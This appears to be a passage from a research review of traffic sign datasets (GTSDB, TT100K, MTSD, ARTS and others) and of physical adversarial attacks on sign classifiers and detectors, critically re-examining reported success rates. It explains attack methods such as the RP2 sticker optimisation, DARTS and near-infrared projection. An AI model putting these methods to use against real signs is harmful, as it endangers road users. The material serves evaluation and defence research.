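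Detectors miss many small signs even without an attack. In tests by Zhu and colleagues, the general detector Fast R-CNN found 24% of signs up to 32 pixels in size, 74% of those between 32 and 96 pixels, and 86% of larger ones. Their own network found 87%, 94% and 88%, so Fast R-CNN's design caused much of the difficulty.

Shrinking the image before detection makes small signs even harder to detect. In *The Mapillary Traffic Sign Dataset for Detection and Classification*, Ertler, Mislej and colleagues (2019) ran one detector on images whose longer side was limited to 4,000 pixels, then to 2,048. Average precision on the smallest signs fell from 73.0 to 52.3, while on the largest it rose slightly, from 93.6 to 94.7. When an attack paper tests distant signs on a detector that shrinks its input, it is therefore especially important to check first that the detector can find the signs without the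 attack.

Small boxes are also easier to get wrong. Tsinghua University's *Tsinghua-Tencent 100K Tutorial* prints the complete label for one image with three signs, the largest 76×68 pixels and the smallest about 19×20. If a detector put the box for the smallest sign 5 pixels too far to the right, its intersection over union with the true box would be about 0.59. The same error on the largest sign would give 0.88. Average precision is therefore most likely to exaggerate an attack's effect on distant signs. (The label has a small fault of its own, because one of its boxes extends 3 pixels past the edge of the image.)

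The background matters because a detector can report a sign where there is none. Zhu and colleagues included scenes with no traffic signs to test whether a detector could tell real signs from similar-looking objects. Researchers also need such scenes to test an appearing attack, because its success rate means little unless they know how often the detector reports false signs without the attack.

Sign size also affects how researchers design an attack. *Fooling the Eyes of Autonomous Vehicles* (2022) describes an attack on a YOLO detector that used a program to paste the altered sign into street backgrounds at random sizes. Including small signs made the pattern work better from far away, but sometimes the optimisation failed to settle on a pattern. The best compromise was to make the sign 10% to 50% of the background's size in four fifths of the views and 1% to 10% in the rest. If these ratios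 refer to width, a typical 80-pixel sign in a TT100K image is about 4%, so most of the views used to optimise the pattern showed the sign much closer than it would typically appear in that dataset.

### The German detection benchmark

Houben, Stallkamp and colleagues (*Detection of Traffic Signs in Real-World Images*, 2013) published GTSDB for a competition two years after GTSRB. They chose 900 still images from video they recorded around Bochum in spring and autumn 2010. The images show towns, countryside and motorways, by day and at dusk, in varied weather. Each measures 1360×800 pixels because the group cut off the bottom of the frame, which mostly showed the car's bonnet.

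The training set has 600 images with 846 signs, and the test set has 300 images with 360 signs. According to Ruhr University Bochum's *The German Traffic Sign Detection Benchmark* (2013), each image contains zero to six signs, which measure 16 to 128 pixels on the longer side. Houben and colleagues tried to show each physical sign only once, but later found one that appears twice. They also kept images of the same sign in the same set, so leakage between training and test images, a serious risk with LISA, is hardly a problem here.

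For the competition, the group sorted the signs into prohibitory, danger and mandatory categories. A team's detector looked for one category at a time, and marking a sign from another category counted as a false alarm. The scoring rule they describe requires an intersection over union of 0.6, so the shifted box in the example above would fail, but it would pass at the more usual 0.5.

Ertler and colleagues later listed 852 signs rather than 1,206. Dataset Ninja, a website that compiles statistics on public datasets, gives the same total, made up of 396 prohibitory, 156 danger, 114 mandatory and 186 other signs, and counts 394 images without labels. Both probably counted only the training labels, because the organisers withheld the test labels for the competition. If so, 300 of the unlabelled images are test images, and the other 94, out of 600 training images, contain no sign. An archive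 that Houben and colleagues released in 2019 includes the test labels.

GTSDB is too small for much current work. The 852 signs cover 43 types, an average of about 20 each, which is very few for training a detector to name the type. The competition task also soon became too easy. In 2016, Zhu and colleagues reported that the best methods had perfect or near-perfect scores on it.

### Tsinghua-Tencent 100K

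TT100K is much larger, though not as large as its name suggests. Zhu and colleagues downloaded 100,000 panoramas of ten areas in five Chinese cities from Tencent Street View, an online street photography service. They cut off the top and bottom quarters, where signs are unlikely, and sliced the rest into four images of 2048×2048 pixels. This should give 400,000 images, but they report 100,000 after discarding some that showed only background. If both figures are right, they discarded three quarters.

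Only about 10,000 of the 100,000 images in TT100K contain signs, with roughly 30,000 signs in total. The downloads broadly match these figures. The project page of Zhu and colleagues offers five sets of images without signs, totaling 82,097 images. Dataset Ninja counts 16,817 images and 29,348 signs in the annotated part, but 6,544 of those images have no labels, which leaves 10,273 with signs. A TT100K image has about 3.9 times as many pixels as a GTSDB image. The claim that TT100K has 32 times the resolution of GTSDB is approximately right only for a whole panorama before cropping.

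Each sign in TT100K has a type label, a bounding box and a mask. Annotators made the mask by marking points along the sign's outline and fitting a polygon or an ellipse to them. The masks make it convenient to add patches by computer. The dataset's Creative Commons licence excludes commercial use.

Most of the sign types are rare. Dataset Ninja lists 221 types, but its table of sign sizes covers only 182, so the other 39 may have no labelled examples. The ten most common types account for about half of the labels. Zhu and colleagues ignored every type with fewer than 100 examples, which left 45. If a remaining type had fewer than 1,000 examples, they made up the difference by pasting distorted drawings of the sign into scenes without signs. For a type with 100 real examples, nine tenths of the training examples would be drawings.

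Results vary widely even among the 45 types. In Tsinghua University's tutorial, the network finds and correctly classifies 98% of the 100 km/h speed limit signs but only 55% of one type of warning sign.

The same physical sign can also appear in more than one TT100K image. Tencent's cameras took a panorama about every 10 metres, and Zhu and colleagues used neighbouring shots to identify signs that were blurred or partly hidden. This is hard to reconcile with Ertler and colleagues' classification of TT100K as a dataset in which every labelled sign is a different physical sign. Anyone who makes a new training and test split should keep neighbouring images together.

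### Mapillary and ARTS

MTSD covers far more places and cameras than TT100K, which comes from a single camera setup. Its images come from Mapillary, a platform where members of the public upload street-level photographs. Ertler and colleagues, who worked at Mapillary, aimed to take 20% of the images from each of North America, Europe and Asia, 15% from each of South America and Oceania, and 10% from Africa. They sampled both urban and rural areas, and chose images from places far apart to avoid repeating signs. The images come from more than 200 makes of camera and range from about 1 megapixel to over 16.

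Fifteen trained annotators fully labelled 52,453 of the 100,000 images, marking every sign with a shorter side of more than 10 pixels. A second annotator checked 5,000 of these images and found that the first had missed fewer than 1% of the signs. A program labelled the other 47,547 images, which show the surroundings of images in the training set. It worked out the relative camera positions, matched signs found by an automatic detector to the hand-labelled ones, and copied the labels across. Any sign the detector missed has no label. A model trained on these images without special precautions may therefore learn to treat some real signs as background, which could make a hiding attack look easier than it should.

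The fully labelled images have 257,543 boxes, or nearly five per image, but only 82,724 are labelled with one of the dataset's 313 sign types. Another 85,122, a third of the total, mark signs that the annotators could not classify, for instance because they were too small or too heavily obscured. Most of the rest are direction signs, information signs and types that the list doesn't cover. Boxes without one of the 313 types can still help teach a detector what signs look like in general, but they can't show whether an attack changed a sign's type.

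Rare types are a problem in MTSD too. Ertler and colleagues write that it has about three times as many types with at least 100 examples as TT100K does, which suggests that around 135 of its 313 types reach that number and more than half do not. The best model in the paper scored 83.4 mAP over all MTSD types, while the same approach, first trained on MTSD, scored 95.7 on TT100K. A model tested on MTSD therefore makes more mistakes without any attack than one tested on TT100K, though its task is more varied.

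Of the fully labelled images, 36,589 are for training, 5,320 for validation and 10,544 for testing. The organisers did not release the test labels, so researchers testing an attack have to use the validation images or make their own split. The dataset is free for academic research. Mapillary (2019) also mentioned commercial research in its launch announcement, but a company would need to check the terms.

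ARTS, the Automotive Repository of Traffic Signs, has more American signs than LISA. *Object Tracking and Geo-localization from Street Images* (2021) reports that the easy version of the original dataset has about 10,000 images, 17,000 labels and 78 sign types. The challenging version has about 20,000 images and 35,000 labels for 171 types, with at least 20 examples of each, photographed from up to 100 metres away. The paper also reports "over 16,000 images" for the whole original dataset, which is fewer than it reports for the challenging version alone. ARTS v2 has 25,544 images, 47,589 labels and 199 types.

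ARTS v2 was also built to support locating each sign on a map, a task that MTSD and GTSDB mostly rule out by design. This requires matching the same sign across several frames, and an attack researcher could use those matches to follow one sign as the car approaches and check whether a patch works throughout. The distribution of sign types in ARTS v2 is very uneven. *Visual and Object Geo-localization (2021)*, a survey, considers this a strength because the distribution on real roads is uneven too. This suits estimates of average performance on the road, but it leaves few examples for testing an attack on a rare sign. ARTS comes with bounding boxes in a widely used format, and the download page from the University of Vermont's *Automotive Repository of Traffic Signs* project states no licence.

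### How the datasets compare

The 2023 survey by Pavlitska and colleagues has a useful table of sign datasets, but several entries are wrong or misleading. It lists 100,000 annotated images for both TT100K and MTSD, although only a tenth of the TT100K images contain signs and a program labelled nearly half of MTSD. It lists three classes for GTSDB, which is the number of competition categories, but the labels also give the exact sign type. The survey dates MTSD to 2017 and gives its images a single size of 920×1080 pixels, but Mapillary released it in 2019 with images of many sizes. The 2017 date may come from Mapillary Vistas, a different dataset. The survey also dates LISA to 2011 instead of 2012.

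The Swedish dataset has about 20,000 video frames, roughly a fifth of them labelled. Houben and colleagues criticise it and similar video collections because the same signs recur and the light varies little, since most of the footage comes from a single trip. The terms in CVL's *Traffic Sign Dataset Summary* (2011), from the computer vision laboratory at Linköping University, require approval to modify the data or use it commercially. On a strict reading, a researcher would need permission to paste a patch into the images.

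The images in the Slovenian DFG set come from a camera car that drove through six municipalities. ViCoS Lab's *DFG Traffic Sign Data Set* lists 6,957 images and 200 sign types with at least 20 examples each. Polygons outline the 13,239 larger signs. The standard evaluation ignores another 4,359 signs that measure less than 30 pixels. This excludes a quarter of the signs, including most of the distant ones, although a physical attack also has to work at a distance.

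Sources disagree most about the Belgian set. Ertler and colleagues report 8,851 signs of 108 types, while Zhao, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Traffic Sign Recognition in Autonomous Driving*, report 7,125 signs of 62 types. Pavlitska and colleagues also report 62 types. All three may describe different selections from the same material. Ertler and colleagues list the set as having no bounding boxes, but the makers of DFG pasted extra signs into Belgian street images, so whole scenes must also exist.

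The table uses figures from each dataset's own paper or page where possible. The figures for the Belgian set, the Swedish label counts, and the number of sign types in GTSDB and TT100K come from later papers.

| Dataset | Region | Images | Labelled signs | Types | Image size (pixels) | Labels | Terms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GTSRB | Germany | 51,840 crops | 51,840 | 43 | 15×15 to 250×250 | type, box within crop | free, with citation |
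| Belgian set | Belgium | mainly crops | 7,125 or 8,851 | 62 or 108 | 11×10 to 562×438 | type | – |
| LISA | US | 6,610 | 7,855 | 47 | 640×480 to 1024×522 | type, box | academic licence |
| Swedish set | Sweden | about 20,000; 3,777 labelled | 5,582 | 20 | 1280×960 | type, box | approval needed for commercial use or changes |
| GTSDB | Germany | 900 | 1,206 | 43 | 1360×800 | type, box | public archive |
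| TT100K | China | 100,000; about 10,000 with signs | about 30,000 | 221; 45 with 100 or more examples | 2048×2048 | type, box, mask | non-commercial |
| DFG | Slovenia | 6,957 | 13,239, plus 4,359 ignored | 200 | mostly 1920×1080 | type, polygon | non-commercial |
| MTSD | worldwide | 52,453 fully and 47,547 partly labelled | 257,543; 82,724 with a listed type | 313 | 1 to over 16 megapixels | type, box | academic research |
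| ARTS v2 | US | 25,544 | 47,589 | 199 | – | type, box | none stated |

Zhao and colleagues have since merged many of these sources into TS-1M, which has 1,267,558 images of 454 sign types, some of them artificially altered copies. They cropped the images to the signs, so TS-1M adds variety for classifiers but no new street scenes for detectors.

### COCO and the stop sign

Microsoft COCO labels only one kind of traffic sign, the stop sign, so attacks on sign recognition in ready-made detectors trained on COCO target stop signs. Zhu and colleagues explain that general image collections are a poor source of signs because their makers search the internet by keyword. Few people upload ordinary street views, and those who do rarely mention the signs in them.

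Three of the 19 attack papers that Pavlitska and colleagues tabulate use COCO. In one, Song and colleagues, from the same group as Eykholt, adapted the sticker method to detectors. Their patterns made YOLO miss a stop sign or detect objects that weren't there, though they ran the physical tests only in stationary settings. In another, Lu and colleagues altered a stop sign so that a detector located it correctly but labelled it as another object, such as a vase.

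These experiments don't test whether an attack can make a detector confuse one sign with another. A COCO detector has to distinguish a red octagon from people, cars and vases, and no other class on its list looks much like one. A speed-limit detector has to tell 30 from 80, which differ by one digit. Changing a digit might be easier than hiding a whole sign, so results on stop signs are a poor guide to results on speed limits. Tests of appearing attacks have a similar gap, because a stop sign is the only traffic sign a COCO detector can falsely report.

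Datasets with many sign types make the missing tests possible. Pavlitska and colleagues show an example from Wei and colleagues, whose attack made a detector trained on TT100K read a 100 km/h sign as 40 km/h. Two other papers in Pavlitska and colleagues' table also use TT100K, one uses GTSDB, one uses MTSD, and none uses ARTS.

Attack papers from 2025 still use the older datasets. Tadessa and colleagues used LISA, while *T2I-Based Physical-World Appearance Attack* used COCO for stop signs and TT100K for speed-limit signs. The COCO and TT100K detectors were trained on different kinds of photographs, so if an attack works better on one sign than the other, the reason may be the training data rather than the sign.

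## How have sign datasets been used to build and score attacks?

Researchers who attack sign classifiers usually take the training data from a public dataset, but a physical test also needs photographs of a real altered sign. Eykholt and colleagues combined LISA, GTSRB and their own photographs for their sticker attack, Robust Physical Perturbations (RP2), which they tested on the classifiers LISA-CNN and GTSRB-CNN.

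### How RP2 computes a pattern

In its simplest form, the method starts from one photograph of a stop sign and searches for a small change that makes the classifier give a chosen wrong answer, such as Speed Limit 45. To find a change that also survives printing and filming, the group minimised

$$\lambda \lVert M_x \cdot \delta \rVert_p + \mathrm{NPS} + \mathbb{E}_{x_i \sim X^V}\left[ J\big(f_\theta(x_i + T_i(M_x \cdot \delta)),\, y^{*}\big) \right]$$

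Here δ is the pattern, stored as a colour change for each pixel of the classifier's input. The mask, M_x, is a grid of the same size with ones where a sticker may go and zeros elsewhere. Multiplying the two removes every change outside the permitted areas, so the program can't alter the background. The mask also fixes the stickers' outline, which is how the group made them look like graffiti.

The size penalty, λ‖M_x·δ‖_p, reduces all the colour changes to a single number and weights it by λ. The choice of p affects how the changes are spread across pixels. With p = 1, the number is the sum of the sizes of the changes, so altering one pixel by 0.8 gives the same penalty as altering four pixels by 0.2 each. With p = 2, it is the square root of the sum of their squares, which is 0.8 for the one pixel and 0.4 for the four, so spreading the change out lowers the penalty.

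Eykholt and colleagues used both versions. They first computed the pattern over the whole sign with p = 1, which concentrated the changes where the classifier was most sensitive. They then placed sticker-shaped masks over those areas and recomputed the pattern with p = 2.

NPS, the non-printability score, comes from the earlier attack with printed eyeglass frames. For each colour in the pattern, the program multiplies together the colour's distances from all the colours a printer can produce, and it adds up the products. If the printer can produce a colour exactly, one of the distances is zero and the colour adds nothing. Suppose a printer had only black (0) and white (1). A mid-grey of 0.5 would add 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25, and a near-black of 0.1 would add 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09.

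The rest of the formula averages the loss over many views of the sign, a method called expectation over transformation. The classifier is f_θ, each x_i is one view from the collection X^V, and y* is the intended wrong label. T_i fits the pattern to the view, so if the sign appears rotated, the pattern rotates with it. The loss J measures how far the classifier's output is from y*.

A common choice for J is the negative logarithm of the probability that the classifier gives to y*. Raising that probability from 0.1 to 0.3 in one view lowers J by 1.10, while raising it from 0.7 to 0.9 in another lowers J by only 0.25. The program therefore lowers J most by improving the views in which the pattern still fails. The views include the real photographs and synthetic variations with random crops, different brightness or a changed perspective.

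### What each source of images supplied

The researchers trained the two classifiers on LISA and GTSRB images and checked them on clean signs from the same datasets. GTSRB-CNN scored 95.7%, a little above LISA-CNN. They used their own photographs to make the pattern and run the physical tests. No existing dataset could have supplied the test images, because they had to put the stickers on a sign and film it.

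The group had no German stop sign to put stickers on for its physical tests, so it trained GTSRB-CNN with American stop signs from LISA. The resulting classifier distinguishes one American sign type from 42 German ones.

This swap may have led the classifier to recognise stop signs partly by the look of the photograph, because all its stop signs came from Californian cameras and all its other signs from a German one. It correctly classified 180 of the group's own 181 stop sign photographs (99.4%), but a classifier that labelled any photograph unlike those in GTSRB as a stop sign would also have scored well. Photographs of German speed limit signs taken with the same camera as those 181 would have been a better check.

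### Results from 15 camera positions

For the stationary tests, Eykholt and colleagues photographed each sign from 15 positions, at distances of 5 to 40 feet (1.5 to 12 metres) and angles of 0 to 60 degrees. Five positions were at 5 feet, three at 10 feet and seven further away. Angles above 30 degrees occurred only at 5 feet. LISA-CNN recognised the clean signs from every position.

The group tested posters of a whole sign with a subtle pattern added, and stickers on a real stop sign. One set of stickers imitated graffiti with the words "love" and "hate", and the other was a set of abstract black and white blocks. In the table below, the counts of all wrong answers are based on the top answer the group published for each position.

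| Altered sign | Classifier | Intended answer | Intended answer given, stationary | Any wrong answer, stationary | Intended answer given, moving car |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stop sign poster | LISA-CNN | Speed Limit 45 | 15 of 15 (100%) | 15 of 15 | 100% |
| Right-turn poster, arrow altered | LISA-CNN | Stop | 11 of 15 (73.33%) | 15 of 15 | – |
| Stop sign, graffiti stickers | LISA-CNN | Speed Limit 45 | 10 of 15 (66.67%) | 11 of 15 | – |
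| Stop sign, abstract stickers | LISA-CNN | Speed Limit 45 | 15 of 15 (100%) | 15 of 15 | 84.8% |
| Stop sign, abstract stickers | GTSRB-CNN | Speed Limit 80 | 12 of 15 (80%) | 13 of 15 | 87.5% |

The graffiti attack's success rate depends heavily on which positions are counted. LISA-CNN classified the stop sign as Speed Limit 45 in 10 of the 15 positions, as Stop in four and as Yield in one, which gives the published rate of 66.67%. The stickers worked in one of the five positions at 5 feet, two of the three at 10 feet and all seven beyond that. Without the 5-foot positions, the rate would be 9 out of 10, or 90%. A car 5 feet from a stop sign should already have stopped or nearly stopped, so a failed attack at that distance protects the car less than one that fails farther away.

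Fifteen photographs are also too few for a precise rate. Each photograph changes the rate by 6.67 percentage points, so the 66.67% for the graffiti and the 80% on GTSRB-CNN differ by only two photographs. If the positions were a random sample of independent trials, the 95% confidence interval would be about 38% to 88% for 10 successes out of 15, 52% to 96% for 12, and 78% to 100% for all 15.

The real uncertainty is larger, because all the photographs in a test show the same sign with the same pattern. If the group had computed and printed a second set of stickers, that set might have done better or worse from every position at once. The tests show that at least one effective set exists for each classifier, which proves a weakness, but they don't measure how often an attacker who follows the method would succeed.

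Some of the attacks succeeded only narrowly. With the abstract stickers at 5 feet and 45 degrees, LISA-CNN gave Speed Limit 45 a probability of 0.37 and Stop 0.31. For the right-turn sign, where the group had increased λ to keep the change faint, the intended answer once ranked first with a probability of only 0.13. If a car ignored every answer with a probability below 0.5, the abstract stickers would succeed against LISA-CNN in 11 positions instead of 15, and the right-turn poster in one instead of 11. The stop sign poster would still succeed in all 15.

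### Results from a moving car

For the drive-by tests, the group fixed a smartphone to a car and filmed as it drove towards the sign on a straight track, starting about 250 feet (76 metres) away and travelling at up to 20 mph. The group used every tenth frame from two consecutive recordings, and saw no significant change in the attack success rates when it used every fifteenth frame instead. Both classifiers gave the intended wrong answer in most frames showing the sign with abstract stickers, while LISA-CNN classified the clean stop sign correctly in every frame.

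Eykholt and colleagues report these rates as percentages, without frame counts. At a steady 20 mph, the car would cover the distance in about 8.5 seconds. A phone filming 30 frames a second would record about 256 frames in that time, or 26 after sampling. Each rate is therefore probably based on a few dozen frames (84.8% would fit 28 out of 33), and neighbouring frames look much alike.

The group suggests that a car would probably classify some of the frames and go with the majority. Because the attack worked in 84.8% of frames, a majority vote over the whole approach would give the wrong answer. A car that gave more weight to recent frames might correct itself, depending on where the remaining 15% fell. If they fell in the last few metres, as the graffiti stickers' failures did, the correction could come too late for the car to stop at the line.

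### How much depended on careful cropping

The group cropped the images by hand, the step that Lu and colleagues criticised, to match the clean photographs it had used to design the pattern. With partly random crops that always contained most of the sign, the abstract stickers became less effective on both LISA-CNN and GTSRB-CNN. The targeted success rate on GTSRB-CNN fell from 80% to an average of 60%.

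The rates fell even though the synthetic views used in the design already included random crops. A looser or off-centre crop changes the stickers' size and position within the classifier's small input, which probably matters most for a pattern designed to produce one particular answer. An automatic system would produce such imperfect crops all the time, so the lower rates better indicate what would happen in a car.

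With random cropping, LISA-CNN misclassified signs in 90% of cases and GTSRB-CNN in 100%. The group points out that any misclassification is a safety risk. But a bad crop can cause an error by itself, and GTSRB-CNN's error rate was lower with careful crops, at 13 out of 15. The group doesn't report accuracy for clean signs under the same random crops, so the stickers may not have caused all of these errors.

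### The dispute over detectors

Besides criticising the cropping, Lu, Sibai and colleagues also objected in their 2017 reply that standard detectors still recognised the stickered stop signs as stop signs when they ran them. Eykholt and colleagues answered that their paper covered attacks on classifiers, not detectors.

Lu and colleagues were right about those particular stickers, but their test was narrow. Eykholt and colleagues had computed the pattern to fool their own classifiers, so the test showed only that such a pattern may not fool a detector, and left open whether a pattern designed for a detector would work. A detector trained on COCO also couldn't have repeated the classifiers' error of labeling the sign as a speed limit sign, because COCO has no speed limit label.

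Researchers soon designed patterns directly for detectors trained on COCO. By December 2017, Eykholt and several co-authors had written a note on extending RP2 to the YOLO detector, and Song and colleagues developed this into a full attack. Because a detector searches the whole frame, this work also answered the complaint about cropping images by hand. Lu and colleagues also changed course, with the attack that made a detector mistake a stop sign for a vase. In 2018, Chen and colleagues followed with the attack that made a detector mistake one for a person or a sports ball.

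These attacks were more conspicuous. Sitawarin, Bhagoji and colleagues (2018) point out in *DARTS* that both Lu and colleagues and Chen and colleagues needed large changes to the sign. One likely reason is that a detector scores many overlapping boxes at several scales, and a hiding attack has to suppress all the boxes that fit the sign, whereas a classifier gives one answer for one crop. Lu and colleagues' claim that detectors were safe was disproved in the same year they made it, but a small sticker that works on a cropped image is still weak evidence of a threat to a detector.

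### Signs that look harmless

DARTS ("Deceiving Autonomous Cars with Toxic Signs") exploits the fact that GTSRB contains only traffic signs. A classifier trained on it must assign one of the 43 sign types to every image, even a company logo. Sitawarin and colleagues altered logos and blank round signs so that the classifier would classify each as a chosen traffic sign, while a driver would see nothing important. They also altered real traffic signs for comparison.

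They trained two classifiers on GTSRB and avoided hand cropping. Their program found round shapes in each video frame, cropped them automatically and discarded answers with low confidence. The German detection benchmark, GTSDB, served to check this whole system on clean street scenes. The main classifier scored 98.50% on the cropped images of GTSRB, but the whole system reached only 77.1 mAP on GTSDB. (The two figures measure different things, but finding the signs clearly added errors.)

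GTSRB's photographs are too coarse to print at full size, so the group altered 22 sharper pictures of traffic signs, along with 7 logos and 18 designs based on blank signs. It tested several hundred altered versions as image files, first as they were and then with simulated changes in brightness, perspective and size. For the road test, it printed two signs of each kind at 30 × 30 inches, mounted them on a pole and drove past with a camera at about 16 km/h.

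| Starting image | Versions tested as files | Success, unchanged file | Success, simulated views | Success, drive-by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic signs | 440 | 54.34% | 36.65% | 92.82% |
| Logos | 140 | 85.71% | 65.07% | 52.50% |
| Blank round signs | 180 | 29.44% | 18.72% | 96.51% |

The blank signs did worst overall in simulation but best on the road, because the group printed only individual signs that had done well in simulation. The 96.51% therefore describes two of the best results out of 180, not the method's success rate. It is still relevant to the threat, since an attacker can select signs in the same way. The altered traffic signs had a further advantage, because they only had to be mistaken for a different speed limit. The group suspects that the logos did worse because one of them had a harder target.

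The drive-by rate also leaves out every frame in which the program found no sign. Suppose a car records 40 usable frames, the program finds the altered logo in 20 of them, and the classifier gives the attacker's intended answer in 10. The rate is then 50%, although the car would have reported the false sign in only a quarter of the frames.

The group also ran the second classifier on the same videos. The better of the two blank signs fooled it in 97.71% of frames, and the better of the altered traffic signs did so in 96.68%. Both classifiers were trained on GTSRB, so this test assumes that the attacker has the victim's training data. On image files, which were not limited to the best signs, the success rate for traffic signs fell from 54.34% on the first classifier to 7.14% on the second.

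Results from one defence also show this gap in GTSRB. The group retrained its main classifier on both clean and attacked GTSRB images. Attacks with altered traffic signs then succeeded in only 2.53% of cases, and attacks with altered logos in 11.42%. The defence was weaker against logos probably because all the attacked images in the training set were traffic signs.

DARTS also includes printed signs that show one picture to the driver and another to a camera at a different height. In photographs taken indoors, the classifier correctly identified whichever picture was visible from the camera's position. This attack does not rely on a weakness in the classifier, so a better training set would not prevent it.

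### Attacks from 2025

Researchers were still attacking LISA-CNN in 2025. In *Adversarial Universal Stickers*, Etim and Szefer (2025) looked for plain black or white rectangles that would make a classifier mislabel any sign when placed in the same position. They trained LISA-CNN on LISA but tested the stickers on images from a different source, Google Street View. For safety, they added the stickers digitally instead of altering real signs.

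The test used only three images, of a stop sign, a yield sign and a merge sign. Each was tested with six arrangements of one or two stickers, and the classifier misread 16 of the 18 combinations. It correctly read only the yield sign with one white sticker and the yield sign with two white stickers. A yield sign is largely white, so white stickers may have changed it too little.

Etim and Szefer chose where to put the stickers by trying every possible position on these same three images. They had no other images on which to test the chosen position, so the evidence falls well short of supporting the word "universal" in the title. Some of the stickers are also large. The most effective single black sticker measures 40% by 50% of the sign's dimensions, or a fifth of the square around the sign, and covering that much could confuse a classifier even without careful placement.

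In 15 of the 16 errors, the classifier predicted "pedestrian crossing". Etim and Szefer do not explain why. The cause may be a quirk of this network or the uneven mix of sign types in LISA, and either would be a reason to repeat the test on a second classifier. They justify using only LISA-CNN by calling it the most common model for traffic sign recognition. That may be true in attack research, but they give no evidence that any carmaker uses it.

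*The Outline of Deception* tests an attack that places a patterned band around the edge of a sign, where it hides less of the number or symbol. The images come from TSRD, a Chinese collection of 6,164 cropped signs in 58 types. The network the paper calls GTSRB-CNN has the same design as the GTSRB-CNN that Eykholt and colleagues trained, but it was trained on TSRD, so results for the two are not comparable.

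The digital test used 265 images, five for each of 53 sign types. All four classifiers under attack had recognised the clean versions of these images, some of which came from their training set. The best attack success rates were 84.09% on GTSRB-CNN, 91.95% on MobileNetV3, 89.23% on ResNet18 and 80.08% on ResNet50. These figures follow the paper's table; its text swaps those for MobileNetV3 and ResNet18. The percentages fit totals of 264, 261, 260 and 261 images better than 265, so they apparently leave out a few images.

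Each figure is the highest rate reached in 100 rounds of optimisation. On GTSRB-CNN, the rate ranged from 31.44% to 84.09% over those rounds. The paper also describes a physical test with signs printed on A4 paper and photographed by phone. As in the RP2 tests, the images were cropped before classification, so the classifiers never processed a whole scene.

Zimmer, Lachnit and colleagues (2025) report the most extensive road tests of the three in *Targeted Physical Evasion Attacks in the Near-Infrared Domain*. They project a pattern onto the sign in near-infrared light, which people can't see but some cameras record. They assume that the car's camera has no infrared filter. They say many modern cars lack one, because filters cost money and make cameras worse in the dark.

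The study uses four of the public datasets. LISA and GTSRB supplied the training images for two classifiers, and Mapillary and GTSDB supplied them for two detectors. None contains infrared images, so the researchers simulated the effect of infrared light on ordinary photographs. They also photographed traffic signs with and without infrared light and released the results as a new dataset, GTSRB-IR-100. The attack succeeded on all the real infrared images and on 88% to 94% of the simulated ones, so the simulation did not overstate the attack's success rate here.

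In computer tests, the attack got a stop sign classified as a speed limit sign in up to 98.49% of cases on LISA but only 76.42% on GTSRB. Success on LISA also fell more slowly as the surroundings got brighter, which Zimmer and colleagues attribute to its fewer and smaller classes.

For the physical tests, the group made ten patterns for each of five aims, such as making a stop sign pass for a speed limit sign or hiding a sign from a detector. From a fixed position, the success rate for each aim was 100% indoors and between 80% (eight of ten patterns) and 100% outdoors. From a car approaching from 30 metres away at 10 or 30 km/h, the attack worked in 79.8% to 99.4% of frames, depending on the aim and the speed.

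The detector results need more caution. The group trained its Mapillary detector on only nine sign types (European speed limits and the stop sign), yet it reached just 64.9 mAP on clean images. (Zimmer and colleagues give 401 classes for the full Mapillary dataset and Ertler and colleagues 313, perhaps because the dataset has since grown.) The group also attacked only GTSDB signs larger than 32 × 32 pixels, which leaves out many of the distant ones.

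Bright light also limits the attack. In the fixed-position tests, the signs received about 1,000 lux on average, while open daylight is often more than ten times as bright. In the simulation on GTSRB, the attack succeeded much less often above about 2,000 lux. It is therefore most plausible at dusk, at night or in deep shade.

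## How far do attack results depend on the dataset, the model and the way the patch is added?

Researchers have usually trained LISA-CNN on American signs and GTSRB-CNN on German ones, so when an attack works better on one network, the cause could be the network or the data. In their 2024 paper, Pavlitska and colleagues trained each network on both datasets to make the comparison fairer. They added a third standard sign classifier, CNN-STN, which learns to straighten and rescale an image before classifying it. They also added five general image networks: ResNet18, MobileNetV2, DenseNet-121, ShuffleNetV2 and EfficientNet-B0. They trained all eight with the same settings.

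Like RP2, their attack first finds the parts of the sign where a change has the most effect, then computes a pattern for those parts only. An "inconspicuous" version penalises colour so that the pattern looks like dirt or graffiti. For each pixel, the penalty is the sum of the squared differences between each pair of changes to red, green and blue. A change of 0.3 in all three makes the pixel lighter or darker and adds no penalty, while a change of 0.3 in red alone adds 0.09 + 0.09 = 0.18. A "visible" version computes the pattern without this penalty, so it can use any colour.

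Pavlitska and colleagues first attacked image files. The inconspicuous attack, meant to make networks classify an American stop sign as Speed Limit 45, fooled all three standard networks, which gave the wrong answer with 80% to 95% confidence. It also fooled ResNet18, DenseNet and EfficientNet, but with only 31% to 47% confidence, and it failed on MobileNet and ShuffleNet. They conclude that the standard networks are unusually easy to fool and that new attacks need testing on a wider range of networks. LISA-CNN was the easiest to fool, so the confidence of up to 90% that Etim and Szefer later reported for its wrong answers is a poor guide to other networks.

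The general networks may be less robust than they appear. The paper lists one set of settings for each attack, and a network may have resisted an attack because those settings happened to work poorly against it. An attacker targeting MobileNet would adjust them. Each result also comes from a single picture of a sign.

### Is it the data or the model?

For the physical test, the group printed altered stop signs, pinned them to a white wall and moved a camera straight towards them. The group tested only the three standard networks. The table gives the share of cases in which each network gave the intended wrong answer.

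| Network | LISA, inconspicuous | LISA, visible | GTSRB, inconspicuous | GTSRB, visible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LISA-CNN design | 100% | 100% | 1.71% | 39.14% |
| GTSRB-CNN design | 52.01% | 61.0% | 2.71% | 4.62% |
| CNN-STN | 0% | 0% | 0% | 100% |

The network design is the same across the top row, so the fall from 100% to 1.71% must come from something else that changed with the dataset. The GTSRB version was trained on more than seven times as many images and had to distinguish 43 sign types instead of 16. The attacker also computed a new pattern for it, aimed at a different wrong answer. Pavlitska and colleagues think LISA's smaller size makes its networks easier to attack, which is plausible but untested. A researcher could test this by cutting GTSRB down to 16 types and about 6,800 images, retraining the small network and repeating the attack. If the success rate stayed near 1.71%,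 neither the number of images nor the number of types could explain the gap.

The network design affects attack success about as much as the dataset does. With LISA as the training set, the inconspicuous attack succeeded in 100%, 52% and 0% of cases on the three designs. The effect of the dataset also varied by design. Changing from LISA to GTSRB lowered the visible attack's success rate on two designs but raised it from 0% to 100% on CNN-STN. Averaged over the three designs, the visible attack succeeded in 54% of cases on LISA and 48% on GTSRB, while the inconspicuous attack succeeded in 51% and 1.5%. On average, then, networks trained on LISA were clearly weaker only against the inconspicuous attack.

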